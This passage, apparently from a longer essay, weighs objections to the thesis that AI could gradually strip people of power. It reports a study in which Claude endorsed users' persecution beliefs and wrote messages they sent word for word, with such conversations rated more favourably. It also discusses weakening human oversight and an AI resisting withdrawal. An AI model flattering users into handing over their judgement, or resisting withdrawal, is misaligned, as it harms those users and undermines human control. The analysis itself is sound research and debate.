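One objection is that people who lose their work could keep their influence by owning the AI and living on its profits. Kulveit and colleagues accept that shares or a basic income could keep people comfortable, but they cite Millidge's observation that England's landowners entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example shows that owning the old source of wealth is not enough to keep power. It is weaker evidence about people who own the new source, and the landowners lost power to other people, not to machines. The bigger weakness of the objection is that most people own few shares, so ownership might preserve human control but leave the majority without any.

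Another objection, to the fourth premise, is that states can regulate AI and redistribute its profits. The reply is that society would then have to rely on the state. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, households can keep spending, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. A country that restricts AI may also fall behind one that does not, and companies gain more from evading rules that cost them more.

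That reply is a strong objection to cash payments but a weaker one to rules that keep people in positions of authority, such as Medicare's requirement that a qualified person make the decision to deny care. However, the dispute over nH Predict shows that it is hard to tell whether that person is still making the decisions.

AI might also help people defend their interests. A faithful assistant could read a 900-page bill, explain who gains from it and help thousands of voters agree on a response. This is also an objection to the fourth premise, because it would make correction easier. Kulveit and colleagues propose "AI delegates" that represent people's interests and keep up with faster competitors. But lobbyists can have delegates too. If a company can afford 10,000 agents and a citizen can afford one, equally faithful assistants could widen the gap between them, so the benefit depends on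 how much AI each side has.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, disputes the premises about replacement and competition. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Electricity had little measurable effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories first had to be redesigned around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. AI spreads even more slowly in high-stakes uses, often for good reason. For example, one hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

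Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control in many ways besides approving every action. They expect that if a rule requires such approval, usually either people will approve actions without checking them or the product will lose out to a less safe one, which fits what happened to Claude Code's permission prompts. They prefer audits, monitoring, restricted access, automatic circuit breakers and actions that people can undo, and they predict that a growing share of human work will be controlling AI.

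They expect companies to want this control because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Where the harm from accidents falls on others, regulators have often stepped in, as they did in meatpacking and aviation. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did best, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

This is a good answer to the fear that competition will fill the world with unreliable AI, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, who also worry about AI that works well. A firm loses money when its software makes errors, but not when its former employees lose political influence. As AI becomes more reliable, firms have less reason to keep people involved.

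The evidence on speed is mixed. The survey is more than two years old and predates most AI agents. Claude's auto mode became a default within months, and Maven also spread quickly, although Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI. Medicine has moved more slowly, as they would predict. Doctronic's AI was still under full physician review months after its launch. Institutions would have less time to adapt in sectors where adoption is fast.

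Later essays defending this view emphasise resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that defences distributed across society are sturdier than trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading, which relies on a single chokepoint. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience matters for diffuse risks too, and that institutions will have to react quickly to effects nobody can foresee. Kulveit and colleagues would probably agree, but they doubt that institutions will keep responding to people they no longer need. The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether institutions can adapt while AI is changing them.

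### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse, such as companies using their profits to weaken regulation, but leave out conflict that slows it down, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. This counts against the fourth premise, because alarm in one domain could strengthen correction in the others. People also respond to what they believe is coming, as when a rumour causes a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden social break that is caused by the expectation of very advanced AI and could come before the technology itself.

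Jedlička is right that a forecast should include opposition, but Kulveit and colleagues do explain why they think opposition could fail. Those who refuse to use AI may be displaced by those who accept it, and a state with enough AI could predict and suppress unrest. Such displacement happened on a small scale when Google withdrew from Project Maven after its workers protested, and Palantir took over the work. In Germany, however, public opposition helped to end nuclear power despite its economic value. Neither case is strong evidence of how a whole society would react to AI, and a violent reaction could itself do serious harm.

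### Attempts to measure disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend without human supervision, and how hard laws are for people to understand. Most of these figures do not exist yet. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) uses public statistics on investment, business adoption, robots, energy demand and jobs, and describes its approach as "diagnostic rather than causal". Such figures can show how much AI an economy uses, but not how well people control it, since a company with many robots may still control them all.

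*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for disempowerment in individual users. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the risk, from none to severe, that each remaining conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. The researchers call these ratings "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values. They looked separately for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

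| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that beliefs were actually distorted | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that a user's actions went against their values | 0.018% | 270 |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable, for example in a crisis | About 0.3% | 5,000 |

The risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of use. In some of the worst cases, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that people sent word for word, and a few of them later told Claude things like "it wasn't me".

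These figures probably miss many people who never returned to report a regret. They could also include false alarms. Over 95% of the model's ratings reportedly fell within one level of a person's rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Severe cases are so rare that wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 2,000 would account for about two-thirds of the rate in the first row.

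In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The models had changed, but the kinds of people who gave feedback, or how much they trusted AI, may have changed too.

Their most important finding for the larger argument is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A developer that trains its models to win approval could therefore encourage people to hand over their judgement, and a rival that refused to train this way might lose customers. This is some evidence for the premise about competition. But someone who lets a chatbot write a break-up message can still vote, strike or stop using the chatbot. The researchers distinguish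 this kind of loss from the lasting, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models the structural kind and estimates how many years remain before it becomes irreversible. It assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity each year and tests rates from 3% to 15%. From this decline alone, an institution would lose half its capacity in about eight years at the 8% rate, 23 years at the lowest rate and four at the highest. The evidence for the 8% figure is also weak. One of the studies cited for it found that people relying on AI lost 10% to 15% of a skill per month, which would add up to more than 70% in a year. The model can show which assumptions matter, but its dates don't measure how much time is left.

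### Forecasts of a tipping point

Several recent warnings suggest that the long period in which people could withdraw deployed systems or narrow their scope is ending. The most specific come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

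Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The forecasters translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. If *s* is the total speed-up and AI accounts for 80% of it on a multiplicative scale, the calculation is roughly

$$s^{0.8} = 2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$$

METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The same formula gives an AI contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4, so the central figure is quite uncertain. Most of METR's best evidence also remains unpublished.

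The group's earlier work is another reason for caution. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly shorter forecasts. The sharp revision came less than three months later, and even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a model that gave this speed-up such a low probability may be wrong again. The group's methods give dates from February 2027 to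 mid-2028, and the group acknowledges that its post was written in a hurry and may contain modelling errors.

Political leaders have begun to repeat the warning. On 30 November, the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. He called this "a dangerous tipping point" and wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact would commit them to human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and AI that benefits the public. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI.

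Burnham was drawing on a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that tests advanced models. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes the Institute's leaders as writing that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. The letter also cites OpenAI's estimate that the use of its research agents in September was worth roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

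The Institute tests models itself, so its judgement carries weight. But Burnham also spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind before the speech, and the AI Futures Project relied on data from Anthropic. These warnings therefore share some sources and are not fully independent. They also concern how quickly AI might improve, not whether people could still withdraw it.

### Whether people could still reverse course

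Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, help to separate the two questions. They describe the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

where the first term is the capability of AI at time *t* and the second is society's capacity to understand, restrict and interrupt it. Nobody has a common unit for the two, so the formula is only a way of thinking. Even if the gap is growing, existing safeguards may still be sufficient. And even if control is inadequate, people are permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic way to restore their influence. A forecast of superhuman AI in 2027 supports the claim that the first term is rising fast. It provides no direct evidence about the last step.

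There is less evidence on reversal, but it is more encouraging. Norwegian doctors detected about as many polyps after their clinics removed AI as they had before the clinics introduced it. The Pentagon replaced Claude within months, but with other AI models, so this shows only that it could change supplier. Going back to the way it chose targets before Maven would be much harder. Each case concerns one system, while the rest of society carried on as usual. Kulveit and colleagues worry instead about a situation in which the organisations that might help others stop using AI depend on it too.

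Fast progress could make it harder to take decisions back from AI systems because people would have less time to notice problems. This would worsen the dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980, that people can change a technology most easily before they know its effects. A much more capable AI might also resist being withdrawn, but that would involve power-seeking, which the argument for gradual loss of control does not assume.

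But fast adoption is easier to reverse in one respect. If AI replaced a country's accountants in two years, most of them could return to work if the systems failed. If the change took 30 years, most would have retired, and few younger people would have learned the job. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring gives institutions time to adapt, but during that time a society can lose the skills it would need to reverse the change.

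Kulveit and colleagues doubt that anyone has a workable plan, but they believe that people can still intervene. Most of the figures they want to collect would measure how much people have handed over to AI, but a society could hand over a great deal and still be able to take it back. To learn whether a society is losing that ability, governments could have a tax office or a hospital group work without AI for a few days each year and record how much of its normal work it completes. If a tax office completed 80% in 2027 and 30% in 2030, its dependence on AI would be growing, regardless of how AI capabilities had changed.
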